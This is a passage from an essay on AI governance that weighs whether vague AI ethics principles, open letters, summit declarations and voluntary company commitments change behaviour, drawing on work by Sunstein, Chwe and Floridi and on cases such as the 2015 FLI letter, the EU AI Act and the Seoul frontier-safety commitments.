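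As in 2023, participants did not weigh principles against each other. A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), at least recorded the conflicts. Participants wrote and rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some wanted no religious commentary and others wanted the relevant Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both demands. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt and, as the researchers acknowledge, often reflects the dominant views.

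Other proposals aim at larger decisions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "democratic coordination" on safety limits. Landemore and Tang (2026) responded in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* by proposing that a citizens' assembly, representative of humanity and independent of labs and national governments, set the pace of development. Their proposal names a decision and a body to make it, though governments and labs would still have to comply. So far, assemblies have taken on smaller questions. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* (2026) describes one in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their local government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations.

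### The academic version of the complaint

Academic ethicists had complained about vague AI principles well before these experiments, though not always for Yudkowsky's reason. Jess Whittlestone and colleagues come closest to him in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019). They argued that widely accepted principles conflict in practice and that listing them hides the conflicts. For instance, using people's data can improve a public service but also invade their privacy, and a document that endorses both good services and privacy doesn't help an official choose. They wanted ethicists to state such tensions openly and work on resolving them. Their warning applies to leaving trade-offs "up to the model."

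For *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents and found that five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, each appeared in more than half. But the documents differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. This is closer to Orwell's complaint about words with many meanings, and it suggests that counting how often a principle appears is a poor way to measure agreement.

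Luke Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2022) calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. "Meaningless" is Yudkowsky's charge. "Isolated" means that the industry and engineering education largely ignore ethics, and "toothless" means that companies face no consequences for breaking a principle. Even a specific principle could still be isolated and toothless.

Brent Mittelstadt's main argument, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), is also about institutions. He warned that agreement on high-level principles can hide deep political disagreement, as Yudkowsky might have, but he mostly compared AI with medicine, which relies on equally general principles. Doctors share the aim of serving the patient, and they have long-standing professional norms, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. He argued that AI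 developers lacked all of these. The comparison makes it harder to separate empty principles from unenforced ones, because the courts and professional bodies that punish doctors for breaking a vague principle also decide, case by case, what it means.

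## Checking whether a vague principle does coordinating work

Some defenders of AI principles go further and claim that a vague sentence can be useful before anybody has decided what it means. Even if it contains no new information, it may change how people act together by letting rivals sign the same document, showing each of them that the others are worried too, or giving lawmakers and critics wording to start from. If they are right, a sentence can fail the reversal test and still be worth publishing.

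### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) described how judges who disagree about fundamentals can often still settle a case. They agree on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, and leave aside the deeper theories on which they differ. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they turn to something more particular.

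A declaration of AI principles does nearly the reverse, since its signatories agree on the abstraction and leave the particulars for later. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007), Sunstein called this kind of agreement, on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech, crucial to making a constitution. He added that living under a constitution takes agreement on particular doctrines and practices. Courts work out over generations what "freedom of speech" covers, but nobody is responsible for interpreting the Paris Call in this way.

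Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to the split between AI policy scholars who worry mostly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry mostly about much more capable systems in the future. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate on policies that both want for different reasons, provided that the problem is urgent and the theoretical dispute looks unlikely to end soon. For example, both camps might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, one because of concerns about fraud and disinformation and the other because of concerns about the open development of advanced AI.

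Stix and Maas want concrete policies, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests, rather than a statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". If the camps agree only on the statement, Stix and Maas call the outcome the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return. Their historical model is the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s. These scientists held to concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty.

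Stix and Maas admit that even a concrete agreement can break down suddenly because nobody has worked out its limits. They also admit that two camps that settle early on one policy may never have the argument that would have led them to a better one.

### Knowing what the others know

Public statements can also matter because they are public. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), Chwe used game theory to explain ceremonies and rallies. When people each want to take part only if others do, they need more than private agreement. Each must know that the others agree, know that the others know this, and so on, which game theorists call common knowledge. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities*, an article about the book, gives the example of a presidential inauguration, where everyone watching learns who the president is and that everyone else has learned it too.

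Suppose that ten AI labs would each like to delay their releases for safety testing, but a lab that delays alone loses customers. With invented numbers, a lab that delays gains 3 if enough others delay too and loses 2 if they don't, while a lab that doesn't delay gets 0. If a lab thinks the chance that enough others will delay is p, the expected value of delaying is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, which is positive only when p is above 40%. If every lab's estimate is 30%, none of them delays, although they would all prefer to delay together. If a joint statement raises every estimate to 50%, all ten delay, even though they have learned nothing new about testing.

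The statement must meet two conditions to have this effect. Labs that would delay must be more likely to sign than labs that wouldn't, or the signatures don't change p. The statement must also specify an action. Ten labs that have publicly endorsed "responsible AI" know that all ten like the phrase, but a lab deciding whether to delay its next model still can't tell what the other nine will do.

### The open letter of 2015

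The commenter on *Applause Lights* who compared Yudkowsky's parody with an open letter added that the letter was a major milestone for AI safety. The letter was almost certainly *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, dates the letter to 11 January 2015 in its notice *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed it, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

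Its signatories called for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", which is very close to the parody's line about avoiding the risks and realising the opportunities, and nobody would assert the reversal. But they also wrote that this research was timely and that researchers could start on concrete directions at once, and some people in the field disagreed. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, said that year that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The institute also attached a document setting out research priorities, which gave readers the specifics.

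Within days, Elon Musk, another signatory, pledged $10 million. The institute cited the letter in its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), and said in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) that it wanted the kind of research described in the priorities document. Nearly 300 teams applied. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million. Their subjects included how AI systems could learn people's preferences, how to keep weapons under human control, and how AI would affect the economy. People with quite different fears could all apply under "robust and beneficial", as one would expect from Sunstein's idea.

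It is harder to tell whether the letter caused the gift. Kumar, writing for the institute, credits the wide agreement among the signatories and quotes Musk: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." If he meant it, the letter worked much as Chwe's theory predicts. Musk was already advising CSER, which studies risks from AI, so he hardly needed persuading that they existed, but he could now see that the researchers publicly agreed with him.

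Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) points to a rival explanation for Musk's gift. He announced it after the institute's conference in Puerto Rico that January, and the people there could have persuaded him without any letter. Open Philanthropy, which added $1,186,000 to the programme, also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, though it valued the programme as the first formal call for proposals in the field. The letter probably helped, but without the priorities document and the $10 million, it would have been hard to distinguish from an applause light.

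### From principles to statutes

The OECD's 2019 recommendation defined an AI system as well as setting out five principles, and European lawmakers later drew on the definition. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning and statistical methods. Critics objected that the list would cover ordinary software. The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, and a month later the EU's negotiators agreed on the Act. Article 3 of the Act follows the revised wording almost exactly, describing a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" dates from the OECD's 2019 version. Many of the same governments helped write both texts, so each text probably influenced the other.

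The match is too close to be a coincidence, so it is evidence that soft law (written commitments that are not legally binding) can influence statutes. But the definition is far more specific than the principles around it, because it helps determine which products the law covers, so the match is poor evidence that vague soft law has the same effect.

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI provides a better case for vagueness. Its 2019 guidelines listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including human oversight, robustness and transparency. These three became headings in the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, where lawmakers added detailed duties, with fines for companies that breach them.

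One member of the group, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had denounced the guidelines as "ethics washing", which means publishing ethical principles to look responsible or to put off regulation, without changing conduct. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, and he complained that the group had removed them under pressure from industry and left a deliberately vague text. He had a point about the text, but the guidelines did not put off regulation. The Commission proposed a law two years later, and the final Act bans some practices outright, including the social scoring of citizens that Metzinger had wanted to rule out.

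### What people did afterwards

Principles might also work more slowly, by changing what a profession takes for granted. In medicine, respect for patient autonomy is as abstract as anything in an AI declaration. But it helped displace the assumption that the doctor knows best, and doctors who ignore it now risk their colleagues' contempt.

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill looked for a similar effect among programmers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios that called for an ethical decision. They told some participants to consider the code of the ACM, a large professional society for computing, and compared their answers with those of a control group. The code had no observable effect. This is strong evidence against the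 idea that reading a code changes people's decisions the same day, but weaker evidence against the slower change seen in medicine, which takes years of training and colleagues who care.

Companies are easier to track than habits of mind. Starting in July 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of those companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

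These scores can't be used to establish whether companies do better on specific commitments than on vague ones, as one might expect. Protecting the weights is among the more specific commitments, yet companies scored very badly on it, perhaps because they prefer not to describe their defences. The researchers also had to write a detailed rubric before they could score anything. A promise to "prioritize research" on AI's risks to society includes no standard for judging whether a company has kept it, so the researchers had to choose one, and a company could reasonably dispute their choice.

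One commitment from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 allows a cleaner check, because it called for a specific document by a deadline. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish a framework for handling severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before Seoul, so the promise can't explain those. But Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first ten days of February 2025, xAI in draft. Four competitors are unlikely to have chosen the same ten days independently of the deadline. The other eight signatories had published nothing that METR counted, and they faced no penalty.

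Later that year, California required the largest developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Its legislators noted that this was already industry practice among major developers, but that some disclosed too little. In this case, lawmakers could build on a voluntary promise, and it was specific enough for them to see who had fallen short.

### Who refuses to sign

An influential government's refusal to sign a text doesn't show that the text has content. At the Paris summit in February 2025, for example, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. His government was also campaigning against diversity and climate policies at home, so the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" alone could have made signing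 awkward. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did too little on national security. Unless this was a cover for following Washington, as some critics suspected, Britain refused partly because the text was too empty.

A refusal to endorse a text is better evidence that the text has content when the refuser objects to something it would require. In July 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act, a complaint nobody makes about a call for responsible innovation.

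The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call in November 2026. Some of them may have objected to its firmer promises, such as the one about shutdown mechanisms, but their absence doesn't establish that. They may also sign later, as Britain did when it joined the second list of signatories. The Trump administration, given its views on regulation, might have stayed away whatever the clauses required.

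### When declarations pile up

Floridi, a philosopher who served on the European expert group, argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that all this signing does harm. Signing requires no sacrifice and refusing can damage a reputation, so everybody signs and hardly anybody changes what they do. Each declaration that leads to nothing then weakens the next, much as printing money lowers the value of every note. Floridi adapts the fable of the boy who cried wolf so that there is a wolf every time, and the villagers stop coming because they have learned that nobody will do anything about it.

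In the ten-lab example, the first joint statement would then raise p to 50% and the tenth would leave it at 30%. Floridi expects the public to react differently from the experts. People who don't follow AI policy closely see summits and declarations and assume that somebody is in charge, which reduces the pressure for binding rules. Critics fear this harm from ethics washing, and it can happen even if every signatory is sincere.

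He does not condemn all soft law. Some of it leads towards binding rules and some of it takes their place, and he offers four signs for telling which is which while a text is still in draft:

- It has an expiry date or a scheduled review.
- Its drafters present it as preparation for a binding instrument, with a timeline.
- It gives specific responsibilities to identifiable actors.
- It sets up some monitoring or reporting.

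Floridi thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for regulation, and he puts the summit declarations from Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi in that class. He makes a partial exception for the OECD principles, because the OECD already had a system of peer review and the EU had the power to legislate.

Floridi supports the claim about declining credibility mostly by analogy, with studies of false alarms and the history of self-regulation in the technology industry. He doesn't measure whether later AI declarations changed less than earlier ones. He says he would be refuted by evidence that successive declarations made binding agreements more likely. The path from Seoul to California's law partly provides such evidence, although a state law is not the international agreement he has in mind. He judged Seoul by the ministers' statement, but the companies' separate commitments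 specified who had to do what by when. Those commitments meet at least his third test and had more effect than he allows.

Company statements pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Soares criticized Altman's draft but hoped that public endorsements of safety would take hold inside OpenAI. The blogger Scott Alexander was warier in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat, while selling oil as usual until then. He also noted that OpenAI wanted to release AI gradually so that society could adapt, which would suggest waiting between releases, yet it was bringing out new systems every few months. He had recently watched the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapse in fraud after its founder had published many well-written statements about doing good.

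Alexander still thought that critics should thank OpenAI and hold it to its word. He pointed to a clause in the company's charter under which OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, typically when that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. He wanted OpenAI to answer in advance questions such as who would decide that the chance was better than even or that the project was safety-conscious, so that it couldn't change its criteria later. He left himself a reminder to check a year later.

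A few months later, in July 2023, OpenAI made a pledge that tested both men's views. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who had helped to lead the team, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had been struggling for computing power and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". So some of the staff had taken the aim seriously, but it hadn't constrained the management. Because the pledge included a number, reporters could at least establish that OpenAI had fallen short of it.

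Observers can use the Paris Call to look for coordination as it happens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google and Meta can serve as a rough comparison group. If only the signatories start to classify incidents alike and warn one another about serious ones, the hedged clause on alerts probably had some effect. If all five companies start at once, a new law or a frightening incident is the more likely cause. The comparison will be worth little unless somebody also records what each company was doing before 9 November 2026, since the companies most willing to sign may have planned to share alerts anyway.
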